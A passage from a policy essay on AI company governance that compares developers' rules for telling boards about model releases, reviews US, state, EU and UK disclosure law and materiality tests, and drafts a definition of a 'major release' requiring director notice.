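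In one situation, both the board and the LTBT must approve Anthropic's Risk Report. They must do so when a decision to move forward depends in major part on marginal risk analysis, which is the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. Requiring a vote here is sensible, since a company under competitive pressure will be tempted by that argument. But it is hard to decide how large a role the argument must play before approval is required. Interpreting the policy is one of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties, so the officer probably judges whether their own decision needs approval.

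Since April 2026, Anthropic has also had to brief the LTBT regularly on model training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses. These briefings could easily give the trustees advance word of a release, although the policy sets no schedule and ties none of them to a launch. The policy doesn't require similar briefings for the board, so the trustees, who elect most of the directors, may hear about a new model before the directors do. The LTBT can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, while the board only has to be consulted.

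Anthropic staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and the board receives quarterly updates on all such reports, including unfounded ones. The company must promptly notify the board of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. At least one director must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. This process could help if managers broke the policy, but it would not alert the board to a launch that complied with it.

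The Responsible Scaling Officer checks major partner deployment contracts for consistency with the policy, but the policy does not require the officer to pass them on to the board. The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). It could restore advance notice this way, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to propose the amendment.

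### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The frameworks that the other four companies published in 2025 give directors an even smaller role. Google DeepMind's framework sets alert thresholds, which are test results suggesting that a model is close to a dangerous level of ability. The February 2025 version sent the company's response plan to internal councils of employees, such as the AGI Safety Council, for review and approval. It did not require anyone to inform the board of Alphabet, Google's parent.

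Under Meta's framework, also from February 2025, staff assess the risks that remain after they have added safeguards, and a leadership team can then approve the release, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. The process does not require anyone to notify Meta's directors. They would have little power to compel notice anyway, because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls a majority of the votes that elect it.

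Microsoft's framework from the same month does mention the board. Executive officers or their delegates decide whether to deploy a model with potentially high-risk abilities, and the whole process falls under Microsoft's normal corporate governance, including internal audit and board oversight. The board could provide that oversight by hearing about the process once a year, so the framework would not have required anyone to tell Microsoft's directors about the GPT-4 test in India.

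xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 makes individual employees responsible for particular risks. It has no step at which directors learn of a planned release.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have not set any threshold for notifying their boards of AI releases. There is a reasonable case for a high threshold, since their directors also oversee advertising, cloud computing and hardware businesses, and the companies ship AI features so often that a notice for each one would make the few important ones easy to miss.

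The table compares the six companies' published rules. The entries for the last four companies describe their 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Event that triggers notice | Who is told | Before or after the decision | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "major" model release, which OpenAI has not defined | The SSC, a committee of four directors | Before release, with no set lead time | Ask for more information, require safeguards, delay or halt the release; the full board can reverse management |
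| Anthropic, normal case | Approval of a Risk Report, every three to six months | The board and the LTBT | Promptly after | The board can use its ordinary powers; the LTBT can demand an outside review |
| Anthropic, when comparison with competitors plays a major role | A Risk Report that relies on the comparison | The board and the LTBT | Before | Approve or refuse the report |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches an alert threshold | Internal councils | Before the response plan takes effect | Approve the plan |
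| Meta | A completed risk assessment | A leadership team | Before | Approve, refuse or ask for more work |
| Microsoft | A model shows potentially high-risk abilities | Executive officers or their delegates | Before | Decide on deployment; the board has general oversight |
| xAI | None for directors | Employees responsible for each risk | Not specified | Manage the risk |

### What the laws require companies to tell governments

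California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a report on each new frontier model and its risks by the time it releases the model. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. It must also send the office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

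New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law closely. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may learn about a model while it is still in training. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which the Act presumes a model meets above 10^25 computing operations. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice, which is one way to comply with the Act, generally send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each covered model by the time they put it on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the whole Code,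 xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused to sign.

Governments can also obtain early notice without a statute. In June 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) described reports that OpenAI had agreed to let the government vet GPT-5.6's customers after US officials asked it to. The request reportedly grew out of talks with two White House offices, though neither OpenAI nor the White House had commented. If the reports are right, federal officials had a say in who could use the model, whether or not OpenAI's directors knew of the arrangement.

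### What the laws require companies to tell directors

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, the "internal governance practices" it uses to make sure staff follow its safety procedures. The law doesn't specify those practices, so a company could comply by giving every decision to a panel of employees, provided it described the panel and followed its own description. RAISE takes a similar approach. A director who relied only on the documents SB 53 requires would learn about a new model from the public report on launch day.

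SB 53 requires large developers to inform directors only about anonymous employee reports. A developer must let employees who work on severe risks report dangers or violations anonymously, and it must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it. Directors can therefore learn things that managers would prefer to keep to themselves, but only if an employee speaks up, and the news can be three months old by then. The requirement might not have covered the Indian test of GPT-4. The law protects warnings of catastrophic danger or of violations of the Act, and Campbell, the former OpenAI researcher who testified about the test, did not think the model very dangerous.

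The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a role for the board. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk to a supervisory body, preferably a specific committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body. The Code separates this oversight from the work of the executives who manage the risks. This body oversees the company's processes, but the Code does not require management to bring each release to it. A company can also assign the role to a board some distance from the people who decide on launches, as OpenAI's use of its Irish subsidiary's directors shows.

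As of December 2026, none of these three laws requires a developer to notify its own board before it launches a model. SB 53 could still make such a rule enforceable, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company wrote "management will notify every director 14 days before a major release" into its California framework, a launch without that notice would break state law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies, but a public enforcement action over a launch kept from the board would embarrass the chief executive.

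OpenAI's and Anthropic's main board rules fall outside this mechanism, whether or not the companies intended this. OpenAI's designated California framework is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does not include the promise to brief the SSC on major releases. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents. A board that wants its notification rule to have legal force should therefore check which document contains it.

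## Borrowing a threshold from corporate disclosure law

OpenAI has promised to brief its safety committee on "major" releases but has not defined "major." Any board that writes its own notification rule has to define it, because directors cannot read about every software update and managers need to know which ones to report. Securities law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Public companies must tell investors important facts but not everything, and lawyers call the dividing line materiality.

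These rules govern what a company tells investors rather than what managers tell directors, so a board would adopt them by choice. Some suit board notification much better than others.

### What a reasonable investor would consider important

The basic test came from a lawsuit over a takeover. In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of a company called TSC Industries and put five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The board agreed to sell all of TSC's assets to National, and TSC's shareholders approved the sale. One of them, Northway, sued, saying the proxy statement (the document shareholders receive before a vote) had left out facts about National's influence and the price.

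In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact missing from a proxy statement is material when there is "a substantial likelihood" that it would have seemed important to a reasonable shareholder choosing how to vote. The fact must be one that would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information shareholders had, but nobody has to show that it would have changed the vote. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion rejected an appeals court's definition as too broad because it covered any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important.

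Whether a fact is material depends on what the reader already knows. Northway complained that the proxy statement did not disclose that National's president chaired TSC's board. But the statement did disclose National's 34% stake in TSC and its five nominees on the board, so the Court would not rule that the omission was obviously important. Similarly, directors who have seen a model's test results every month need less explanation of its launch than directors who have never heard of it.

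Marshall gave two reasons for rejecting "might". Companies would face heavy liability for trivial omissions, and managers, fearing that liability, would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Liability is hardly a concern for a board notice, since few people would sue over a small release missing from the directors' papers. Volume is a concern, as the Boeing litigation showed, but nine directors, unlike thousands of shareholders, can tell management to send less. The threshold for notifying a board can therefore be somewhat lower than the one for investors.

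The Court also held that doubts about whether a fact is important should be resolved in favor of the people the rule protects, partly because management controls what the document contains. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to directors, who often have no other source of information.

The *TSC* test suits a notification rule well because it concerns information that people need before they make a decision. A board could change a few words to require notice of a planned release if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable director would consider the release important in deciding whether to question, delay or stop it.

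### Weighing probability against size

A model release may go badly or never happen. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a similarly uncertain event, a corporate merger, in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). For two years, Combustion Engineering talked to Basic, a maker of materials for the steel industry, about a merger, while Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 Basic accepted an offer of $46 a share, and people who had sold their shares after the first denial sued.

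Basic wanted a bright-line rule, one based on a single easily checked fact. It argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on the deal's price and structure. Supporters of this rule said that disclosing early talks could mislead investors because such talks often collapse, that negotiations need secrecy, and that managers need a rule they can follow. The Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that investors can understand that a merger may fail, and that the need for secrecy doesn't affect whether the talks are important. It agreed that a bright-line rule is easier to follow, but wrote that a rule based on any single fact must cover either too much or too little.

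Instead, the Court adopted a test from an earlier case that weighs the probability of an event against its likely magnitude to determine whether it is material. Talks about a merger that would transform a company can be material even when the merger is far from certain. Signs that a deal is likely include board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between senior people.

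A board could judge how close a release is from the same kind of evidence, such as whether management has booked a launch date, given a partner's engineers access or started to draft the announcement. The Court's first example, a board resolution, would not work here. It is good evidence for investors that a deal is serious, but directors who have already passed a resolution on a release don't need notice of it.

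A notification rule should adjust this test by requiring managers to estimate the danger on the assumption that the release goes ahead. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if released, and there is a 50% chance that management will release it. Multiplying the two gives a 1% chance of disaster, which makes the matter look least important at the stage when directors could most easily influence it.

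*Basic* also doesn't settle when a company must report. The case was about whether a company's public statements were accurate, and the Court expressly did not address the timing of disclosure. A board that copied only the test would still have to set a deadline.

### The 5% rule of thumb

Accountants long used a much simpler test, usually treating an error of less than 5% in a company's accounts as immaterial. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, addressed this practice in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). The bulletin describes a company whose errors overstate its profit by 4%. Its managers and auditor conclude that they can leave the errors in because none exceeds 5%. The staff disagreed that the managers and auditor could assume this. They accepted a percentage as a first step, but said that "exclusive reliance" on one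 has no basis in accounting literature or law.

The bulletin lists circumstances in which a small error may well be material. The error may turn a loss into a profit, hide a change in a trend, conceal an illegal transaction, affect whether the company complies with regulations or loan terms, or raise managers' bonuses. An error in a small division counts for more if management has told investors that the division is important to future profits.

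Several of these have close equivalents in an AI company. A release with little expected revenue may still warrant notifying the board if it would breach the company's safety framework or a contract, if someone's bonus depends on the launch date, or if management has told the board that this line of research is central to the company's future.

Managers must also add up small errors, since several can be material together. The staff was especially suspicious of managers who deliberately kept misstatements just under a percentage limit. Their intent suggests that they thought investors would care about the difference, though it does not make the error material. Similarly, directors have good reason to want to know about a large release if the company split it into five small updates to avoid telling them.

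The bulletin represents the views of the SEC's staff and is not a binding rule. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts told an SEC advisory committee it had held up well after 25 years. One of them was Lynn Turner, the bulletin's architect, so his support was to be expected. Managers often treat errors well above 5% of earnings as immaterial too, commonly arguing that abnormally low earnings that year inflated the percentage.

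### Why statistical significance was not enough

A scientific threshold might seem safer than a financial one. Matrixx Initiatives, which sold the cold remedy Zicam, had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. When investors sued the company for not disclosing them, it argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant, that is, to rule out chance by the usual standard.

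The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). According to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, the main reason was that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so reasonable investors may too. Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test* notes that the Court looked instead to the source, context and content of the reports. The mere existence of reports does not make them material, because people who take any popular drug will sometimes fall ill for other reasons.

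AI companies have the same problem with their evidence. If a model helps a tester toward a biological weapon in two of forty attempts, and the previous model did so in none, the difference is not statistically significant. The directors would still want to know, particularly if a biologist had checked the two answers and found them sound. Two anonymous complaints that a chatbot was rude would not normally justify a notice, but the strange replies from Sydney in 2022 might have justified one if anyone had connected them with an unreleased model.

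### A hypothetical preview

A hypothetical example shows how these tests differ. An AI company with $50 billion in annual revenue plans to offer a limited preview of a new model. Managers expect the preview to earn $5 million and estimate a 2% chance that it will lead to a disaster costing the company $10 billion.

The expected revenue is $5 million, or 0.01% of the company's $50 billion total. The expected loss is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, which is 0.4% of revenue. A 5% test sets the threshold at $2.5 billion, so a manager who relied on it would report neither figure to the board. Commercial size was also a poor guide to the importance of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had presented as a research preview.

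Much depends on what the 5% is measured against. Accountants usually compare errors with profit, not revenue. If this company made a profit of $4 billion, the expected loss would be 5% of it. At a profit of $2 billion, it would be 10%. If the company lost money that year, as AI developers often do, the percentage would be meaningless.

Multiplying probability by magnitude also hides the size of the possible loss, which directors would care about. A 2% chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of $200 million, but the company could easily absorb a $200 million loss, while $10 billion is a fifth of its annual revenue. *Basic* calls for a balance between probability and magnitude, which leaves room to treat a rare but enormous loss as important, and a reasonable investor might well want to know about a 2% chance of losing $10 billion.

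So far the calculation includes only the company's own losses. Suppose the disaster would also do $150 billion of harm to outsiders that the company would never have to pay for, perhaps because criminals used the model to shut down hospitals and power grids. Total harm would then be $160 billion, and 2% of that is $3.2 billion, or 6.4% of revenue. The preview now exceeds the 5% threshold, even though the model and its chance of failure are the same.

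| What the company counts (hypothetical) | Amount | Share of revenue | Above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue from the preview | $5 million | 0.01% | No |
| Expected loss to the company | $200 million | 0.4% | No |
| Loss to the company if the disaster happens | $10 billion | 20% | Yes |
| Expected harm to the company and outsiders | $3.2 billion | 6.4% | Yes |

This is still a fragile way to decide. If managers estimate the chance of disaster at 1.5% instead of 2%, the expected harm falls to $2.4 billion, or 4.8%, and they don't have to notify the board. Nobody can estimate the risk of an unprecedented event that precisely, and the people making the estimate may want to launch.

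Revenue is also an odd way to measure harm to other people. If the company doubled its revenue to $100 billion, the same preview would fall to 3.2% and no longer need notice, although hospital patients would be in just as much danger. A fixed threshold makes more sense. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A board could require notice whenever staff saw a credible way for a release to cause harm on that scale.

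Harm to the company's mission has no natural monetary value. Suppose the hypothetical company's managers intend to skip a test that its published safety policy requires. The lost trust might eventually reduce revenue, but a board charged with developing AI safely would want to know about the plan even if revenue were unaffected. The simplest solution is a yes-or-no trigger that notifies the directors whenever a release departs from the safety policy.

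The risks of small releases also add up. If the company ran thirteen such previews in a year, its expected losses would reach $2.6 billion, or 5.2% of revenue, without counting harm to outsiders. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%. No single preview would trigger the 5% test, so a board that relied on it would need a running total of expected losses.

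### Form 8-K and its four-day clock

US public companies file Form 8-K when an event on a fixed list happens between their regular reports. The list includes a change of auditor, the departure of a senior officer and a major contract outside the ordinary course of business. Most filings are due within four business days, according to the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*.

Some items on the list, such as the departure of the chief financial officer, require almost no judgment. Others apply only if the event is material, which the company has to decide. According to SEC staff guidance (2017), the triggers generally cover subsidiaries as well as the parent, so a public company usually cannot avoid the list by acting through a subsidiary. An AI company with several legal entities would need the same provision in its notification rule.

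The deadlines vary with the circumstances. *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that a company may have longer to report certain financial obligations if neither it nor its affiliates are party to the agreement that creates them. This is sensible, since a company may not learn immediately about an agreement between other parties.

The item most relevant to AI is 1.05, which the SEC (2023) added for cyberattacks. A company must report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, not of discovering it. If engineers find a breach on Monday, June 1, 2026, and management decides on Friday, June 12, that it is material, the report is due on Thursday, June 18, seventeen days after the discovery.

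The SEC saw that companies might delay the decision in order to delay the report, so it required them to decide "without unreasonable delay" and gave examples of what it would not accept. If a board committee makes the decision, the company may not deliberately postpone the committee's meeting beyond the usual time. It also may not change its procedures to gain time, or wait for a complete investigation when it already knows that attackers have reached its most valuable systems.

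Some companies had asked for a numerical trigger, such as a percentage of revenue. The SEC refused because an incident can seriously damage a company's reputation, or expose many people's data, without crossing a financial threshold. It also declined to let companies save incidents for their quarterly reports, because a company hit early in the quarter would report at about the same time as one hit at the end, despite having known for weeks longer. The same objection applies to informing directors through a Risk Report that appears every three to six months.

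The SEC also did not exempt attacks on other companies' systems, because investors care about a loss of data wherever the data was held. But a company generally needs to use only its regular channels of communication with its suppliers and need not make special inquiries. OpenAI's directors would have gained little from that version of the rule during the GPT-4 test in India. A notification rule that covers partners has to create a channel for getting information from them as well as a duty to report it.

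Companies have used their discretion under Item 1.05 freely. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* counted 41 companies that reported new cyber incidents on Form 8-K between April 2024 and early 2025. Only 15 did so under Item 1.05. The other 26 used Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events, which the law firm links to SEC guidance from May 2024. Most of the companies, then, did not treat their own incidents as ones the rule required them to report. They may have been right, and by reporting at all they told investors more than they had to. Nobody can count the incidents that companies judged immaterial and did not disclose.

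### European rules on long processes and large deals

The EU has struggled to define when a gradual decision becomes reportable. Its Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to publish inside information, which is precise, non-public information likely to affect the share price significantly. In *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of Daimler's chief executive, Jürgen Schrempp, who had discussed leaving with the chairman of the supervisory board more than two months before the company announced his resignation. The court held that a step in such a process, such as that conversation, can itself be inside information.

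The court also declined to follow the American approach to uncertain events. A future event counts only if it has a realistic prospect of occurring, however large its effect on the share price would be. A 2% chance of disaster would probably fail this part of the test, even if the disaster would be terrible, so *Basic* is the better model for a board worried about rare catastrophes.

Since June 5, 2026, EU law has not required listed companies to publish the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process. They must publish the final event as soon as possible after it occurs, and keep the earlier steps confidential until then. The change spares investors announcements about plans that may not go ahead. Investors can wait because they have no part in the decision, but a director who learns only the final outcome can no longer influence it. A board notification rule should therefore require notice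 at an intermediate step, such as when the company completes safety tests or chooses a launch date.

Britain relies more on numerical thresholds. Under the UK Listing Rules in force since July 2024, a commercial company in the main listing category must announce any transaction that reaches 25% of the company's size on any of several measures, including gross assets and the price paid relative to the company's market value. Related transactions within twelve months count together. Before the 2024 reform, shareholders also had to approve transactions of that size, but now they usually only receive the announcement.

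These tests are easy to apply to an acquisition but nearly useless for a model release. A launch is not a transaction, and even if it were, the rules exclude deals in the ordinary course of business. The price of a chatbot subscription also gives very little indication of what the model can do, although the price of a deal is a fair measure of what shareholders stand to lose.

The British rules on related parties, such as directors and large shareholders, offer a more useful idea. When a company makes a deal with one of them, the threshold drops to 5%, the board must approve the deal in advance, and directors with a conflict of interest cannot vote on it. The rules require more scrutiny of a smaller deal when the people arranging it may profit personally. A board could also lower its own threshold for a release that determines an executive's bonus, or for a partnership with a company in which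 the chief executive holds shares.

### Whose interests the tests protect

All these rules exist to protect investors, so they are of limited use to a board concerned with safety. Under Item 1.05, harm to customers or strangers counts only to the extent that it affects the company. The SEC contrasted its rule with the health department's rule on leaked medical records, which focuses on what the people affected need to know. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* explicitly does not address whether events may matter to investors for non-financial reasons.

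The SEC wants to narrow this focus further. In January 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, cited Marshall's remark about an avalanche in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* to justify reviewing the main disclosure rules outside the financial statements. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms* reports that in February he called for grounding disclosure in financial materiality. Goodwin's *SEC Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that disclosure reform was at the proposed-rule stage in July. If a board simply wrote "material under US securities law" into its notification rule, the rule could cover less as the SEC cut back its requirements.

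The mismatch is especially clear at OpenAI, whose directors must disregard stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. Under a reasonable-investor test, they would receive information chosen for its relevance to those interests. Asking what a reasonable director would want to know avoids this problem, provided the rule covers harm to the public and the company's mission as well as its finances.

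Most disclosure also comes after the event. A cyberattack has already happened when the four-day deadline starts to run, and investors can do little except sell their shares. The proxy statement in *TSC* is an exception, so that case is a better source for a board's threshold than Form 8-K, even though Form 8-K's rules are more detailed.

Finally, managers apply these tests themselves, even though their own conduct is often in question. This is acceptable in securities law because investors can sue and the SEC can investigate. A board's internal rules have no comparable outside enforcement, and the board may never learn that management judged a release too small to mention.

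When auditors discover that a company may have broken the law, American law requires them to make sure that its audit committee is adequately informed, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential. The SEC staff pointed out that this duty applies whether or not the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to board notification, because it takes the decision whether to notify away from managers and bases it on the type of event rather than its size.

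### Combining a list with an open standard

A fixed list is simple enough for a junior employee to apply. If the rule requires notice before a company releases a model's weights, nobody has to predict the consequences or argue with a hurried executive about whether the release is important. A director can also check afterward whether management complied. But a list can include only events its drafters thought of. A list of new models, for instance, would not have covered ChatGPT.

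An open standard can cover events that nobody foresaw. It also lets management leave out a release that technically fits the list but plainly doesn't matter. But it depends on someone recognizing in advance that an event is important, and the managers of a fast-growing company are busy, optimistic and eager to ship. OpenAI's managers might well have judged ChatGPT unimportant under *TSC*, even if they were acting in good faith.

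A board gains by using both a list and a standard because they fail in different circumstances. The list should cover events that are easy to identify and usually important, and the standard should cover the rest. Numbers can help if a release above a certain cost or scale always requires notice but a release is not exempt just because it is below that figure. This follows the SEC staff's treatment of the 5% rule while removing the temptation to rely on the number alone.

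A board could put the combination in a few sentences:

> Management shall notify every director before any release on the attached list. It shall also notify them of any other release that a reasonable director would probably consider important in deciding whether to question, delay or stop it, taking account of possible harm to the public and to the company's mission. A release may be important even if it falls below a numerical limit. If in doubt, management shall give notice.

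Following the last sentence would be costly in securities law, where an unnecessary filing can move the share price and expose the company to lawsuits. Inside a company, an unnecessary notice takes a few hours of staff time and a few minutes of each director's. Directors who receive too many notices can shorten the list, but they can't correct for too few as easily, because they won't know what they have missed.

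## Defining which releases and partner deployments require notice

To write the list in a rule that combines a list with an open standard, a board has to decide which facts about a release should always require notice. The candidates are how new the model is, its training compute, its test results, its users, its powers, the strength of its safeguards and whether its weights are released. Each misses something important, and managers can get around most of them.

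### New models and training compute

A company knows when it has trained a new model, so "any new model family" is the easiest trigger to apply. It would cover GPT-4 and most of the launches that make headlines, but it would miss ChatGPT and lead to arguments about what to call a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which beat some of its existing models at programming, without the safety report that usually comes with a launch. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025). That may have been fair, since OpenAI had stronger models at the time, but OpenAI chose the label itself and gave it as the reason for not publishing a report. Notice should depend on whether a product uses a newly trained base model (the general model that staff refine into products), whatever its name.

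Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, leaves less room for dispute. Staff can estimate it before training starts, which could give directors months of warning, and the California and EU laws already use it. A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, also set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds like these favor what people can measure, even where nobody can fully measure the risk.

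Compute has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong, because later training and the compute used to run a model now matter more than they did. A developer can train a model below the threshold, then match the performance of one above it by using far more compute on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calls this a big challenge for compute rules, though it adds that many current techniques stop helping after a point. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites other ways to stay under the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

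*Inference Scaling* offers one possible fix, a lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models that staff have trained to benefit from extra running time. *Beyond Training* treats compute as a useful but insufficient first screen, which is about right for a board too. A cut-off of 10^25 operations would spare directors a notice about a small translation model, but the other triggers would still need to apply below it.

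### Measured capability

Test results are closer to what directors care about. When OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical in September 2026, it had concluded that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Directors need to hear about such a finding before a release.

However, a capability trigger covers only the dangers a company tests for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement; OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that made many lonely people dependent on it would not reach any of the framework's thresholds.

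Scores also depend on how hard the testers try, and OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A manager who wants a low score can order fewer tests or leave out tools that customers will have. If the trigger covers any model that "may have reached" a threshold, weak testing is less useful for avoiding notifying the board.

### Users and powers

Before a launch, management can only forecast how many people will use a product. OpenAI expected modest interest in ChatGPT, which had a million users within five days. A rule should therefore count the people who could use a product, not the number management expects to use it. Managers could still use a waiting list to keep that count just under a limit, so "open to the public" works better as a test than a number.

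User numbers are more reliable when a company moves existing customers to a new model, because it doesn't have to forecast demand. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI made new voice models, which can listen and respond continuously, the default for both paid and free users. User numbers still miss small groups for whom mistakes are unusually serious, such as hospital patients or soldiers, so a rule has to name those groups.

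New powers can make an old model riskier. A chatbot's errors have direct effects once it can send email, spend money or operate a computer. But a notice requirement triggered by new powers would miss gradual changes, such as an agent going from working alone for ten minutes in January to ten hours in June. Customers can also add powers by connecting a model to their own software. Managers could try to pass off a new power as an "integration", so the rule should list specific actions and account for whether a person approves each step.

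### Safeguards and weights

A company can make a model more dangerous just by loosening its filters or monitoring it less, and may have a financial reason to do so. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra at about 20%.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. SplxAI, an AI security company, ran more than 1,000 simulated test cases and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse, CyberScoop reports. OpenAI had said that the newer model needed more explicit instructions, but following OpenAI's advice on writing them did not solve the problem in SplxAI's tests. SplxAI has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells security testing, and a chatbot going off topic is not catastrophic. Still, a rule requiring notice when safeguards weaken would have given OpenAI's staff a reason to make this comparison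 and report it, whether or not GPT-4.1 was a "frontier" model.

This trigger misses products whose safeguards were poor from the start. It also produces false alarms because staff adjust filters all the time, so the rule needs a margin for small declines. The easiest way to game it is to change the test. In November 2025 OpenAI reported adding mental health and emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for GPT-5.1. The addition was sensible, but staff can't detect a decline with a new test unless they also run it on the old model.

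Releasing a model's weights is the simplest trigger for notice and the hardest to dispute. This trigger misses theft and leaks, which are unplanned. Managers could avoid it by calling a wide release "research access" or by giving a copy to only one partner. It also covers many small models that do little harm.

*Frontier AI Auditing* raises the possibility of using several thresholds, any one of which would be enough to require an outside audit of an AI system. The same approach suits board notification because a manager who avoids one threshold still has to avoid the others, although it means the board will receive more notices.

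### Previews, version numbers and staged releases

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, as a "research preview". The *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports no significant increase in risk, and adds that the company was eager to see people use the model "in ways we might not have expected". The chance of unexpected uses is a good reason to run a preview and to tell directors about it. A board can safely exempt only small previews whose users have agreed to be testers.

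A release's version number should not affect whether it requires board notice. A company may give a minor improvement a new whole number for marketing reasons, or put out a large one as a "point" release.

Staged releases are harder because there may be no single launch day. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) describes one example, the customer-by-customer release of GPT-5.6 that US officials requested. For a release like this, the board needs one notice describing the whole plan before the first customer gets access. If the plan gives access to twenty customers in July, two hundred in August and the public in October, those stages need no further notice. If management later decides to open the model to the public in August, it has to send another notice.

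### Small releases that add up

Anthropic once had a rule that could serve as a template for adding up small changes. From October 2024, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model following its main training. Effective compute adjusts raw compute for better training methods. Suppose the last model took 2 × 10^26 operations and the new one takes 5 × 10^26, with methods twice as efficient. Raw compute has grown 2.5 times, but effective compute has grown five times, so the new model needs an assessment. The company's own staff estimate the efficiency gain, which gives them some room to choose a figure that suits the company.

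Anthropic previously used a three-month interval but lengthened it because frequent testing was making the tests worse. Directors would probably also read notices less carefully if they received a full one every few weeks.

OpenAI checks every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, but it does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exemption makes sense for a report that will soon be obsolete. A board should not copy it in its notice rule, since a company that releases a better model every month could use it every time.

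The choice of baseline matters more than the length of the period. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and the rule requires notice if that rate falls by more than five percentage points. Three updates lower it to 96%, 94% and 92%. If each update is compared with the previous version, none requires notice, because each drop is only two points. The third update does require notice if the baseline is the model the directors last heard about, because the rate has fallen six points since then. The model now complies with four times as many dangerous requests.

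### A draft definition

The following wording puts these choices together. The numbers are starting points, and a board should adjust them to its company.

"Release" means giving anyone outside the company the use of a model, or changing what a released model can do or who can use it, regardless of name, price or version number. Previews and tests on live users count as releases, but access for up to 100 people who have agreed in writing to test a model does not. A release is major if it: (1) is the first release of a base model that took more than 10^25 operations to train; (2) offers a general-purpose model to the public in a new product, makes a model the default for more than a million people, or serves children, patients, police or armed forces for the first time; (3) lets a model spend money, send messages, run software or operate equipment without a person approving each step, when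 it could not do so before; (4) weakens a safeguard against serious harm, including by a fall of more than five percentage points on a test of that safeguard; (5) involves a model that has reached, or may have reached, a capability threshold that no earlier notice described; (6) lets anyone outside the company keep a copy of a model's weights; or (7) departs from the company's safety policy, or goes ahead without either a safety review or the reviewing body's written confirmation that it needs none. The reviewing body may confirm this for a whole class of routine updates. Every major release requires notification. Items 4 and 5 also require consultation, and items 6 and 7 require approval.

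The aggregation rule sets the baseline:

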